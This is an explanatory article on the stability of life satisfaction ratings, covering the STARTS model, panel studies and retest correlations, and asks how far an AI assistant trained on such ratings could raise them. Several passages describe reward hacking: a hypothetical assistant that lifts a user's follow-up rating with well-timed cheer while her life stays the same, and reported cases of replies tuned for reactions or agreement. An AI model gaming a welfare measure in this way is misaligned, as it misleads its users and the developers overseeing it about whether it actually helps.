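# How stable are life satisfaction ratings, and how much could an AI assistant move them through the moment of answering?

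## What is a life satisfaction rating, and how could an assistant be rewarded for raising it?

A life satisfaction rating is a person's answer to a question about how satisfied they are with their life as a whole, often on a scale from 0 to 10. Psychologists have studied these ratings for decades. By 2023, close to 90% of the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) asked about life satisfaction in national household surveys, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025).

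Some researchers now want to judge AI assistants by measures of this kind. Assistants such as ChatGPT learn largely from judgments that people make during a conversation or right after it, and a reply that pleases someone immediately can be bad for them over a year. A rating of life as a whole looks like a better target, but people still give it at one moment. Their answers are similar across years, yet part of each answer reflects only the occasion on which they gave it. An assistant trained to raise ratings could therefore succeed either by helping its users live better or by influencing the moment in which they answer.

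### The questions and their scales

The standard wording for official surveys comes from the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025): "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" The respondent picks a number from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The OECD prefers to label only the two ends of the scale because phrases such as "somewhat satisfied" are hard to translate consistently and people interpret them differently. A survey with room for only one question on subjective wellbeing should ask this one.

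Psychologists often use a longer instrument, the Satisfaction With Life Scale (SWLS), which Ed Diener and three colleagues published in 1985. Respondents rate their agreement with five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). "I am satisfied with my life" is the closest to the OECD question. Two others concern the present. "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" compares life with the person's own standard, while "The conditions of my life are excellent" is about circumstances. The remaining two concern the past. One is "So far I have gotten the important things I want in life", and the other is that, given a second life, the respondent "would change almost nothing". The five answers add up to a score between 5 and 35, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. On the copy of the questionnaire that the University of Connecticut hosts, *Satisfaction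 with Life Scale* (2024), 20 counts as neutral and 31 or higher as extremely satisfied. The SWLS exists in 39 languages and is the most widely used measure of life satisfaction, according to *Measurement Invariance and Construct Validity of the Satisfaction With Life Scale*, a study of volunteers in Vietnam.

### Why researchers call it a judgment

The OECD distinguishes three things that people often call happiness. Life evaluation, which includes life satisfaction, is a reflective assessment of one's life. Affect is how a person feels, usually around a particular time. Eudaimonia is the sense that one's life has meaning and that one is living it well. Someone with a bad toothache may feel wretched all afternoon and still, on reflection, rate their life an 8.

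In *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (2018), the psychologist Richard Lucas traces the distinction between life satisfaction and affect to a 1984 article by Diener, who called life satisfaction measures "cognitive" because respondents have to think about their lives and consciously choose the answer that fits. Survey designers build this distinction into their wording. The OECD asks how happy or worried people felt yesterday to measure affect, but uses the deliberately loose phrase "these days" when it asks about life satisfaction. It also tells interviewers that the life satisfaction question is meant to capture an evaluation, not the respondent's current emotional state.

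Researchers have long known that people's answers can reflect things other than what the question asks for. Diener, Inglehart and Tay (2012), in *Theory and Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that ratings hold steady while a person's conditions stay the same and move when those conditions change, as a good measure should. They also concluded that question order, current mood and the mode of presentation can influence ratings, and that researchers can control these influences in most cases. For example, the OECD advises putting the life satisfaction question near the start of a questionnaire, after neutral items such as age and household composition, and never directly after questions about income, crime or discrimination. A context effect is any change in a rating that comes from the circumstances of answering rather than from a change in the person's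 life.

### Five people, two ratings

Research on these ratings often uses the same few statistics. They can be defined with the invented answers below, from five people who answered the 0–10 question twice.

| Person | First rating | Distance from average of 6 | Second rating | Distance from average of 7 | Product of distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | −3 | 6 | −1 | 3 |
| Ben | 5 | −1 | 4 | −3 | 3 |
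| Carla | 6 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 7 | +1 | 10 | +3 | 3 |
| Elif | 9 | +3 | 8 | +1 | 3 |

The variance measures how much people's ratings differ from one another, and is the average of the squared distances from the mean. For the first ratings, it is (9 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 9) / 5 = 4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 2 points in this case, and is in the same units as the scale. The second ratings happen to have the same variance and standard deviation.

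The retest correlation shows how closely people keep their places relative to one another. It equals the average product of each person's two distances (12 / 5 = 2.4) divided by the product of the two standard deviations (2 × 2 = 4), which gives .60. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same relative position, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the first rating did not help predict the second.

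A retest correlation can be high even if everyone's answers shift a lot, as long as they shift by similar amounts. In the table, the average rose from 6 to 7. Subtracting one point from each person's second rating would bring the average back to 6, but the correlation would still be .60.

The effect size d measures a shift in the average as the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. Suppose the two columns came from two groups of users, one with an old assistant and one with a new one. Then d = (7 − 6) / 2 = 0.5. With a standard deviation of 2, a d of 0.1 would be a shift of a fifth of a point.

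Reliability is the share of the variance that does not come from random error, such as when someone wavers between a 7 and an 8 and picks one. If wavering accounted for 1 of the 4 units of variance in the first ratings, reliability would be 3 / 4, or .75. We can't calculate reliability from the table, because Ana's jump from 3 to 6 may reflect a new job, a pleasant afternoon or a careless answer, and we can't tell which from two ratings. Researchers therefore ask people twice within a period too short for their lives to change, or follow the same people for many years. Lucas reports that he and two colleagues asked the question at the start and end of a one-hour interview, and the two answers correlated at only .62. Analyses of long-running panel surveys have put the reliability of the single question at about .67 in one case and about .75 in another.

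This is one reason for asking five questions, as the SWLS does. If the errors in five equally good answers are independent, they partly cancel, and the error variance of the average drops to a fifth of that of a single answer. In the example, that would raise reliability from .75 to about .94. But a cheerful mood can push all five answers the same way, so averaging doesn't remove it. Because this influence is systematic, it counts towards reliability, so a reliable score can still depend partly on the moment of answering.

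### From a rating to a training signal

Developers shape much of an assistant's manner through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare candidate replies and say which they prefer, and training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely. A developer could use the same procedure with life satisfaction ratings in place of these preferences. A user would answer the life satisfaction question some time after one or more conversations with the assistant, perhaps a day or a month later. The developer would record the answer, or its change since the last time, as a reward for the assistant's earlier behaviour. Training would then make behaviour that preceded high ratings more likely and behaviour that preceded low ratings less likely, whatever the reason for the ratings.

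A single rating collected weeks later is a poor guide to which of a hundred replies raised it. Machine-learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Slingshot AI handled it for Ash, the mental health support chatbot it runs. The team trained a second model to read a conversation and predict 39 things about the user's later behaviour, including voicing an insight, thanking the assistant, breaking off the session and coming back within a given number of days. They combined these predictions into one weighted score. For weak replies in real dialogues, they generated alternatives, scored them, and trained the assistant to prefer the highest-scoring version over the lowest.

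In simulated conversations, choosing replies by predicted return alone improved the outcome less than half as much as choosing by the combined score. A developer who wanted higher life satisfaction ratings would have an even rarer signal to work with, and would probably also end up with a model that predicts the rating from the conversation and an assistant that learns to raise that prediction.

Zhu and colleagues gave weight to return visits and to predicted behaviours that bear on the user's welfare, such as gaining an insight or reporting having acted. They did not train on a clinical measure of symptoms. They considered the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on symptoms of depression, but judged that they could not measure changes in its scores at their scale, because surveys burden users and those who drop out bias the results. The app can record return visits automatically. They argue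 that returning is a precondition for clinical benefit and cite evidence that heavier users of Ash improve more on the PHQ-9, though this association need not be causal.

### The case for a wellbeing mode

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for training on later outcomes in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*. They want every provider to offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode optimised for long-term wellbeing. The default assistant could stay as it is. In the new mode, users would choose a role for the assistant, such as a coach who challenges them, and could always overrule it.

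Their central example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a kind reply, and a rater who sees one exchange will like it. Repeated for weeks, it can lead the user to put off looking honestly at the situation, but raters who judge single replies never penalise this effect.

To catch such cases, Anderson and colleagues propose asking users who agree to it about clarity, regret and progress towards their own goals, days or weeks after a conversation. Providers would use the answers first to evaluate the assistant and then, "where validated", to train it. The proposal mentions the SWLS only as a tool for evaluation at the level of whole studies. For training, they rank the options by cost. The cheapest is to score single replies for features that psychology links to wellbeing, such as inviting the user to take another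 person's perspective. A model that predicts a conversation's eventual outcome from its early part, much like the one behind Ash, costs more. The most expensive option is to compare whole courses of conversation by how they turned out. Training an assistant directly on life satisfaction ratings would therefore go slightly beyond what the paper recommends.

The paper says little about gaming the measure. It does discuss reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure while missing its purpose, but it treats this as a risk of today's quick substitutes, such as engagement and emotional resonance, and offers long-term outcomes as the remedy. It concedes that follow-up answers can be biased and sparse, and replies that the present substitutes also shape people's lives while nobody audits them. It lists manipulation among the failures that training should explicitly bound, without saying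 how a developer would detect it. A follow-up answer is itself a substitute for the outcome it reports, and an assistant rewarded for it has a reason to influence it. The condition "where validated" helps only in part, since a questionnaire can track wellbeing well when nobody is trying to raise the answers and less well once an assistant is being trained to raise them.

No developer is publicly known to train an assistant on life satisfaction ratings, so the idea remains a proposal, although unannounced use is hard to rule out. The closest statements come from OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August 2025 that the company would be proud if users got good advice and their "life satisfaction is increasing over years" (PC Gamer, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says some folk are using AI*). In the same post, he described the bad case as people thinking they feel better after talking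 to ChatGPT while it nudges them away from their longer-term wellbeing (Storyboard18, *AI dangers*). He was describing success and failure, not a training signal. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published the same month, gives as measures whether users leave having done what they came for and whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) see the same gap across the field. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, they write that studies of how AI affects people over time are usually done after a model has been developed and rarely inform its training. They want methods for turning such evidence into training objectives, and they cite recommender systems as a warning. Platforms that once optimised for clicks moved on to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by whether people kept using the platform.

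### A better life or a better moment

A user who has been lonely since she moved to a new city might rate her life a 6. Over a month, the assistant helps her find a choir and get back in touch with an old friend. Her evenings improve, and at the next follow-up she answers 7. In another version, training has shifted the assistant towards warm talk about whatever is going well, because ratings were slightly higher after such talk. She answers the follow-up an hour after one of these conversations and gives a 7, though her evenings are as empty as before. This is an exploit, meaning behaviour that raises the rating through a context effect without improving the user's life. The training update uses the same 7 in both cases. An exploit can develop without the assistant planning to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whatever behaviour happened to precede higher ratings.

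Training on simpler signals has already produced smaller examples of this. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies would earn a "love" reaction from users. Effusive good wishes scored above a plain goodbye, and some high-scoring replies ended the conversation prematurely, which they described as "reward-hacky". In the Ash simulations, Zhu and colleagues found that selecting replies for signals such as agreement and appreciation raised predicted return and lowered the signs of distress in users' messages. Distress fell because the simulated users were writing less and disclosing less, not because their welfare had improved. The combined score, which the company built to prevent this, produced no statistically significant change in distress. Neither case involved life satisfaction ratings, and the second involved no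 real people, but in both a measure improved for reasons unrelated to how anyone's life was going.

The line between only raising the woman's rating and helping her is not always sharp. Talking about what is going well might, with repetition, permanently change how she sees her life, and that would help her. Even an hour of good cheer is worth something to a lonely person, though it isn't what the question is meant to measure.

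Survey designers limit context effects because they want an undistorted answer and they control what comes before the question. In training, the assistant's own words may come before the question, and the assistant is rewarded for whatever raises the rating. Sending the follow-up days later and outside the app would reduce the assistant's influence on the answer, though a daily user may well have talked to it that morning.

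In the table of five people, the average rating rose by a full point while the retest correlation stayed the same, so the correlation can miss a rise in the average. Stability might still limit what an assistant could gain by improving the moment of answering. If most of the difference between people's ratings lasts for years, only a small part depends on the occasion, which would seem to leave an assistant little to exploit. Whether this limit is real depends first on how stable the ratings are.

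## How much of a rating stays the same over years?

Most people who rate their lives above average this year will do so again next year, but fewer will in ten years. Ratings shift both because answers waver from one occasion to the next and because people's lives change. Wavering lowers the retest correlation by the same amount after one year as after ten, while life changes accumulate and lower it further over time. Researchers can therefore separate the two effects by tracking how the correlation falls as the interval grows. They usually use the STARTS model, which splits each rating into parts that last for different lengths of time.

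### The parts of a rating

STARTS stands for Stable Trait, Autoregressive Trait and State. The psychologists Kenny and Zautra published a first version in 1995 as the trait-state-error model. It treats each rating as a sum:

rating = average + stable component + slowly changing component + remainder

The average is the mean of everyone's ratings in that year. The other three terms describe how far one person's rating is from that average, and why. In the equations of *Modeling reciprocal effects in medical research*, the average can change from year to year, but each person's stable component stays the same.

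Suppose a man answers in a year when the average rating is 7. He is a contented person and his circumstances are secure, so his stable component is +1. He divorced last winter, so his slowly changing component is −1.5. He is in a good mood on the day of the interview and picks the higher of two numbers he was considering, so the remainder is +0.5. His rating is 7 + 1 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 7.

A year later the stable component is still +1. A fixed fraction of the slowly changing component carries over, and new events add to it or subtract from it. If the fraction is .79 and nothing new happens, −1.5 shrinks to about −1.2 after one year and −0.5 after five. The remainder is new at each yearly interview. It contains everything that does not last until the next one, including both real influences of the day and mere wavering. Lucas and Donnellan (2012) point out in *Estimating the Reliability of Single-Item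 Life Satisfaction Measures* that models of this kind usually count all of it as measurement error.

Researchers use the word "state" for two different parts of a rating. In the name STARTS it refers to the remainder, and *Longitudinal relations between child emotional difficulties and parent-child closeness* follows that usage. *Stability and Change of Well Being* (Schimmack, Krause and colleagues, 2009) uses "state variance" for the slowly changing component and "error" for the remainder. It reports that about half of the reliable variance is state variance, which fades over several years. A reader who took "state" here to mean momentary mood would greatly overestimate how much of a rating an assistant could influence through a well-timed conversation.

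### Why the correlation levels off

The model gives a formula for the retest correlation. Let t be the share of the variance in ratings that comes from the stable component, and a the share that comes from the slowly changing one. The rest of the variance comes from the remainder. Let β be the fraction of the slowly changing component that carries over from one year to the next. The model assumes that the three components are unrelated to one another, that the remainders in different years are unrelated, and that t, a and β stay the same throughout the study.

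If we measure ratings in standard deviations from the mean, the retest correlation is the average, across people, of the first rating times the second. Each rating is the sum of three parts, so multiplying the two gives nine products. Seven of these pair unrelated parts and average out to zero across people.

One of the two that are left is the stable component multiplied by itself, which averages t. The other is the slowly changing component multiplied by its own later value. After k years, β^k of the original value is left, mixed with new influences that have nothing to do with it, so this product averages a·β^k. The correlation between ratings k years apart is therefore:

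r(k) = t + a·β^k

Ehrhardt, Saris and Veenhoven (2000), in *Stability of life-satisfaction over time*, derived this formula with different letters and applied it to the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that interviews the same people every year. They used data from the 5,483 adults in West Germany who answered the 0–10 question in all of the first eleven interviews, from 1984 to 1994. They estimated that the stable component made up 29% of the variance, the slowly changing component another 29% and the remainder 42%, with a yearly carry-over of .79. The table below shows the curve calculated from these values. Its last column shows the average correlation they observed between interviews each number of years apart.

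| Years apart | From the stable component | From the slowly changing component | Predicted correlation | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .29 | .23 | .52 | .52 |
| 2 | .29 | .18 | .47 | .47 |
| 5 | .29 | .09 | .38 | .38 |
| 10 | .29 | .03 | .32 | .29 |
| 20 | .29 | .00 | .29 | no data |

The slowly changing component loses about half of its influence every three years and is almost gone after twenty. The stable component contributes .29 at every interval, so the curve flattens out at .29. None of the remainder carries over from one rating to the next, which lowers the whole curve, so the formula gives only .58 even for ratings a very short time apart.

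The levelling off is partly an inference from the model, since no one can observe an infinite interval. Ehrhardt and colleagues also fitted a version without a stable component. It needed a carry-over of .93 to match the data, and it predicted that the correlation would keep falling, to about .13 after twenty years. The version with a stable component had one extra parameter and fitted better, with a chi-square statistic (which is larger the worse a model fits) of 62 rather than 100. A third version, in which only the stable component and error affected ratings, fitted far worse, with a chi-square of 2,194. The evidence that people's relative positions change is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the correlation eventually stops falling. Ehrhardt and colleagues allowed that later interviews might favour the version without a stable component.

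### The effect of answering every year

The table's only ten-year correlation, between the first and eleventh interviews, is .29, a little below the predicted .32. The first interviews also differed in the correlation between neighbouring years, which rose from .45 for the first two interviews to .56 for the last two (the paper's summary gives .54). Under the model, it should have stayed constant.

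Ehrhardt and colleagues considered two explanations for the rise. One was that the participants were getting older, and older people's ratings are more consistent. A comparison of age groups found that five years of ageing could account for only about a fifth of the rise. The other was that people learn with practice to answer the question more precisely. This would shrink the random part of their answers, so the ratings should spread out less while the amount that any two years have in common stays the same. The data fit this pattern, with the standard deviation falling from 2.06 in 1984 to 1.79 in 1990, while the covariance between neighbouring years, which is the correlation before dividing by the standard deviations, fluctuated without a trend. Schimmack and colleagues later found that long-standing members of the same panel also gave more consistent answers over six weeks than newcomers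 did.

The floor is probably lower, at .25 or less, for people who have not had practice answering the question. Ehrhardt and colleagues adjusted their correlations to what they would have been if everyone had answered as imprecisely as in the first year. The adjusted correlations average .45 at one year and .25 at ten. The ten-year figure is below the published floor of .29, even though it should still include a little of the slowly changing component.

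### Why researchers need four interviews

The formula has three unknowns, t, a and β, so estimating them requires correlations over three different intervals. Two yearly interviews provide only a one-year correlation, and a third interview adds a two-year correlation. A fourth adds a three-year correlation, which is enough to solve for all three unknowns.

With the German estimates, the correlations at one, two and three years would be .519, .471 and .433. The first drop is .048 and the second is .038. The stable component contributes equally to all three correlations, so it doesn't affect the drops. Each drop is β times the one before, so β is .038 / .048, or about .79. From β we get a = .29, and then t = .29.

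In practice, four interviews are a bare minimum. If chance raised the three-year correlation by .01, to .443, the same calculation would put β at .58 and the stable share at .40. If chance lowered it by .01, to .423, the two drops would be equal, β would be 1, and the calculation would give no floor. Errors of this size are common in samples of a few thousand people, so trustworthy estimates require many interviews over a long period.

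With only three interviews, a researcher has to leave something out of the model. *Personality and Life Satisfaction in the SOEP* (2019), a post on Ulrich Schimmack's blog Replication Index, used the same German panel and put the yearly carry-over for life satisfaction at .95, which would suggest that nearly everything changes slowly and nothing is permanent. A later post, *Personality and Wellbeing Revisited*, added a fourth measurement, extending the data to twelve years. With random error removed, about 55% of the variance came from a stable component and 44% from a changing one. Both analyses are by one researcher and were not peer reviewed, but they show how much the choice of model can affect the answer.

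### What other panels and meta-analyses found

The most cited estimates come from *How stable is happiness?* (2007), in which Lucas and Donnellan fitted the STARTS model to two nationally representative panels, one German and one British. The stable component made up 34–38% of the variance, the slowly changing component 29–34%, and the remainder 28–37%. The floor for correlations between ratings in these panels would therefore be between .34 and .38, somewhat higher than in the first eleven years of the German data.

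The estimates agree more closely if we leave out the variation that doesn't last beyond a single interview. In the German analysis by Ehrhardt and colleagues, the stable component makes up 29 of the remaining 58 percentage points, or half. In Lucas and Donnellan's ranges, its share is between 50% and 57%. Schimmack and colleagues combined fifteen years of German interviews with a second interview after six weeks, and also concluded that the stable and slowly changing components contribute about equally to the reliable variance.

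Meta-analyses combine retest correlations from many studies with different intervals by fitting one curve to them, so no single study has to follow people for decades. In 1994 the sociologist Ruut Veenhoven found that the correlations approached about .20 as the interval grew. His curve implied a correlation of about .7 at an interval of zero, where perfect measurement would give 1. Dividing .20 by .7 gives the stable share of the reliable variance, just under 30%.

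Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi repeated the analysis in 2005 with larger samples. According to Schimmack and colleagues, the correlations this time levelled off at around .25 for both single questions and longer questionnaires. Longer questionnaires contain less random error, so their correlations should have levelled off higher. Because they didn't, the stable share of the reliable variance came out at 50% for single questions but only 36% for longer questionnaires. Nobody has a settled explanation for this gap. It may come from the studies themselves, since few had followed people for very long, and the single questions and longer questionnaires were used in different studies.

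The later meta-analysis *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016) applied a model with stable, changing and unreliable parts to the pooled correlations. Changing influences accounted for between 42% and 56% of the reliable variance in life satisfaction, self-esteem and affect, compared with 17% for personality traits such as extraversion. The changing influences on wellbeing also lasted longer than those on personality. This fits the German finding that the slowly changing component takes about three years to halve. Because these influences fade slowly, ratings can look almost permanent in a study of two or three years.

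### Six years with the longer questionnaire

Most of the panel evidence comes from single questions. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* (Hinz, Mehnert-Theuerkauf and colleagues, 2025) used the five-item SWLS in Leipzig. About 9,700 residents completed it between 2011 and 2014, and 4,999 of them completed it again by post about six years later. The retest correlation was .66. Correlations for the individual statements, which contain more random error than the total, were lower, at .52 to .56.

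The average score was 27.0 on both occasions, on a scale from 5 to 35, because individual gains and losses cancelled out. The standard deviation of the changes was 4.3 points, so if the changes followed a normal distribution, about a third of the participants' scores rose or fell by more than four points.

A correlation of .66 after six years is far higher than the .36 that the German estimates predict for a single question over the same interval. Some of the difference arises because the SWLS is more reliable than a single question. Hinz and colleagues cite earlier studies of the SWLS that found correlations of .82 after two weeks and .81 after four weeks. If the questionnaire's maximum possible correlation is about .82, then about 80% of the reliable differences between people remained after six years, compared with about 62% in the German panel. These figures are rough because the short-term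 correlations come from other samples, and two earlier studies found correlations of only .74 after 15 days and .70 after ten weeks.

The sample may account for some of the rest. The participants' average age at the start was 57, when jobs and families change less than they do at 25. Among those under 40, the retest correlation was .54 for men and .57 for women, although there were only 270 participants that young. People who dropped out had also been 0.2 standard deviations less satisfied at the start, and the study can't show how much their ratings changed afterwards.

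Hinz and colleagues had only two measurements, so they could not separate the stable component from the slowly changing one. A correlation of .66 would result if 66% of the variance were permanent and nothing changed slowly, or if 40% were permanent and another 40% faded with a yearly carry-over of about .93. After another twenty years, the correlation would still be .66 in the first case but about .46 in the second, which would make them easy to tell apart.

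### One correlation, opposite conclusions

Before researchers had such models, they argued for years over whether happiness is a lasting trait, like extraversion. Schimmack and colleagues point out that both sides were looking at much the same correlation, roughly .4 to .6 between ratings ten years apart.

In 1987, Paul Costa and colleagues reported a correlation of .48 between wellbeing ratings made nine years apart. They concluded that the effects of people's environment on wellbeing were "limited in magnitude, duration, and scope". David Lykken and Auke Tellegen argued similarly in 1996 from a ten-year correlation. Veenhoven estimated the ten-year correlation at about .4 in 1994, but concluded that the environment had a strong influence and that traits might explain less than 20% of the variance.

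They disagreed about the part that did not repeat. Suppose the ten-year correlation is .40. If the other 60% of the variance is random error, people's true positions have not changed at all. If the ratings contain no error, that 60% reflects real change, and most of the original order has gone. If 60% of the variance is reliable, which is realistic for a single question, two-thirds of the reliable differences (.40 / .60) are still in place, though some of those will fade later. We can't tell which case is true from the correlation alone, so the estimate of random error matters a great deal.

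Researchers also disagreed about how to read a correlation. A 40-year study had found correlations averaging .23, and Veenhoven concluded that happiness in young adulthood explains only 10% of happiness in late adulthood. Stones, Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues (1995), in *Happiness has traitlike and statelike properties*, inferred that he had squared the correlation and argued that the unsquared figure gives the share of variance that is stable. On their reading, stable differences accounted for 40% of the variance over ten years and 30% over forty, and up to 20 percentage points more with better questionnaires.

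The formula above supports Stones and colleagues on this point. If ratings were half stable and half fresh noise, the correlation between two sets of them would be .5, the same as the stable share. Its square, .25, is the share of the variance in the second ratings that one could predict from the first, and it is lower because the first ratings contain noise as well. Hinz and colleagues use the square when they write that the first SWLS scores explain 44% of the variance six years later. Both numbers are correct, but only the unsquared correlation estimates how much two sets of ratings have in common.

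Stones and colleagues had weaker evidence for their claim that happiness is more like a trait than a state. They reanalysed three studies, including one of people caring for elderly relatives and one of residents in institutions who received psychosocial treatment, and attributed 80–99% of the variance to lasting differences between people. Schimmack and colleagues object that the intervals were too short for the slowly changing component to change much, so it was mistaken for a stable one. The analysis also counted changes as situational only if the treatment or the caregiving arrangement had caused them. If a resident lost a close friend during the study, any effect on their happiness would have been counted as error.

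Veenhoven had raised similar objections himself. In his reply, *Two state-trait discussions on happiness* (Veenhoven, 1998), he added that his critics had addressed a different question from his. He wanted to know whether a better society could make people happier on average, which is possible even if differences between people last. He also pointed out that a high correlation over time doesn't prove that a trait exists. People with a good position in society usually still have one ten years later, and would be relatively satisfied both times even if they had no disposition to be happy.

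That last argument also applies to the STARTS model. The "stable trait" in its name is whatever stays constant during the study. A cheerful temperament, a chronic illness, a secure income or a habit of never choosing the ends of a scale would all count. Ehrhardt and colleagues chose the more neutral term "stable stocks", which includes social position and relationships along with personality.

### How far the ratings are like a trait

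The description "largely trait-like" is accurate over one year but less so over longer intervals. In the German estimates, the expected one-year correlation is .52, about 90% of the .58 maximum that the remainder allows, so people's reliable positions hardly change between yearly interviews. A little over half of the reliable differences remain after ten years, and if the floor is real, the share eventually settles near half. The meta-analytic estimates for longer questionnaires and Veenhoven's older estimate put this long-run share closer to a third. The figure for personality traits is 83%, so this evidence doesn't support giving life satisfaction the same label.

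Ratings are also more stable among older people. In Ehrhardt and colleagues' model, the stable share was 26% among people under 35 and 36% among those over 55, and the yearly carry-over rose from .68 to .84. Anusic and Schimmack likewise found that stability increases with age. Schimmack and colleagues warn that practice can imitate this effect in a panel, because participants gain experience with the question as they age. But practice can't easily explain a difference between age groups that have answered equally often, so some of the effect is probably real. A young user's rating can therefore change more over the years than an older user's.

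An assistant might ask about life satisfaction a day or a month after a conversation, which is a much shorter interval than any in these panels. With the German carry-over, the slowly changing component would lose only about 2% of its influence over a month. Nearly all the variation that could plausibly depend on the moment of answering is therefore in the remainder, which makes up 28–42% of the variance in the yearly panels. The panels can't show how much of that remainder is a systematic effect of the day and how much is people wavering between a 7 and an 8.

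## Is the part that changes between occasions real or noise?

Part of a life satisfaction rating is new at each yearly interview. Some of that part comes from real influences, such as a quarrel at breakfast or an unexpected compliment, and an assistant could learn to produce influences like these. The rest is random error, which has no systematic cause for an assistant to learn.

### Why one answer a year is not enough

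Suppose two men would normally rate their life satisfaction 7, but this year both answer 8. One has just heard that his daughter passed her final exams, and would answer 8 at any time that day. The other can't decide between 7 and 8, and might answer 7 five minutes later. Next year both answer 7. Their records are identical, although a real influence raised one rating and chance raised the other.

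Interviewing them for another thirty years would not help. In the STARTS model, the stable share t and the slowly changing share a leave a remainder, which consists of the occasion component, with a share o, and random error, with a share e:

t + a + o + e = 1

The correlation between ratings k years apart is t + a·β^k, which doesn't include o or e. Yearly interviews are therefore enough to estimate t, a and β, and subtracting t and a from 1 gives the sum of o and e, but every way of dividing that sum fits the data equally well. For example, if t and a are .29 each, o could be .40 and e .02, or o could be .02 and e .40.

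To separate real changes from noise, researchers need another measurement that shares the influences of the occasion but not the random error. They have asked the same question again a few weeks later, compared the answer with other answers from the same interview, and repeated the question at the end of the interview.

Ehrhardt and colleagues had estimated the occasion component using a figure for random error from other studies with short intervals, which suggested that it made up 23% of the variance. Subtracting this from the 42% remainder in their German data would leave 19 percentage points, nearly half the remainder, for the occasion component. Schimmack and colleagues objected that the 23% came from different samples and looked too low, because random error is 30–40% in studies that repeat the question within an hour. If random error were 35%, the occasion component would shrink from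 19 points to 7.

### A second interview after six weeks

Schimmack and colleagues collected both yearly and six-week retest ratings from the same people, so they did not have to borrow figures from other studies. Some long-standing members of the German panel completed the questionnaire again six weeks after their regular yearly interview. They rated their life as a whole from 0 to 10, and also their health, household income, housing and leisure. A new nationally representative sample of people who had not been in the panel before answered the same questions twice, six weeks apart.

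Among the panel members, life satisfaction ratings six weeks apart correlated at .71 (.72 in the paper's text). The correlation with the previous year's rating was .62 for the regular interview and .57 for the retest. Something in the ratings therefore lasted six weeks but not a year. The paper first compares .72 with .57 and concludes that 15% of the variance consists of real influences that look like error in yearly surveys.

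That comparison overstates the occasion component. It uses the lower of the two yearly correlations, and their average, about .60, leaves a gap of 11 or 12 points. The slowly changing component also explains about 3 of those points, since it made up about 32% of the variance and kept 99% of its influence over six weeks but 89% over a year. The occasion component would then be 8 or 9% of the total variance.

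The full statistical model gives almost the same answer. It allows the error terms of the two answers, given six weeks apart, to correlate, which they should not do if they are pure noise. The correlation was .23. Error made up 37% of the variance in the model, so the occasion component is about 8.5% of the total (.23 × .37). Schimmack and colleagues round .23 and .37 up and arrive at about 10%. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a single retest. The 99% confidence interval for the correlation runs from .03 to .43, so the occasion component could be between 1% and 16% of the total.

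The paper's formula for the six-week carry-over of the slowly changing component, 1 − β^(6/52), is probably misprinted. With a yearly carry-over of .89, it gives about .01. Without the "1 −", it gives .99, the value in the paper's results.

The 10% in this study reflects influences that lasted at least six weeks, not passing moods. If a cheerful afternoon had raised someone's first rating, the effect would have gone long before the second, and the model would have counted it as error. A parent's two-month stay in hospital could contribute to the 10%, but so could remembering the earlier answer and repeating it. Schimmack and colleagues acknowledge that a notable part of the occasion component may come from the method of measurement rather than short-lived changes in wellbeing.

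### Comparing life as a whole with its parts

Researchers can look for influences that last only a day by comparing a person's answers to different questions in the same interview. A good mood should raise someone's satisfaction with their health, home and income as well as with life overall, whereas wavering between a 7 and an 8 on one question should not affect the others. If all of someone's ratings are a little higher than usual on the same day, random error is unlikely to be the cause.

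Lucas and Donnellan (2012) applied this idea to national panels in Germany, Britain, Australia and Switzerland, with more than 68,000 people. They first fitted the usual model to life satisfaction alone, then added people's satisfaction with parts of their lives to account for influences common to several answers. This raised the estimated reliability of the life satisfaction question by an average of 16%.

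The 16% increase in reliability was relative. According to *An Existential-Humanistic View of Personality Change*, which used these estimates to justify asking a single question, the average reliability in the larger model was .72. Dividing .72 by 1.16 gives about .62 for the simpler model, so the influences of the occasion made up about 10% of the variance. Lucas quotes reliabilities of .67 and about .75, which would make the difference 8 percentage points, but they come from different sets of panels.

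The German six-week study allows a similar comparison. Schimmack and colleagues averaged each person's satisfaction with health, income, housing and leisure, then correlated the error terms of this average with those of life satisfaction in the same interview. The correlation was only .18. If a passing influence moved both measures equally, it would account for about 7% of the variance in each. The stable components of the two measures correlated at .97, so people who are lastingly satisfied with their lives are nearly always lastingly satisfied with these parts of them.

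Six weeks later, the correlation between the error terms of the two measures had dropped to .07 and was no longer statistically different from zero, so the influences common to all the ratings had mostly disappeared. But the error terms for life satisfaction alone still correlated at .23 across the six weeks, so most of what lasted seems to have been specific to that question. People remembering their earlier answer, or habitually interpreting the question in a particular way, would explain this pattern better than a hard month that affected all their ratings.

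The two estimates from this study therefore overlap by only about 2.5 percentage points. Influences that lasted six weeks make up about 8.5% of the variance, and influences common to the ratings of one day make up about 6.5%. Together they make up about 12.5%, counting the overlap once, though these figures all have wide margins of error.

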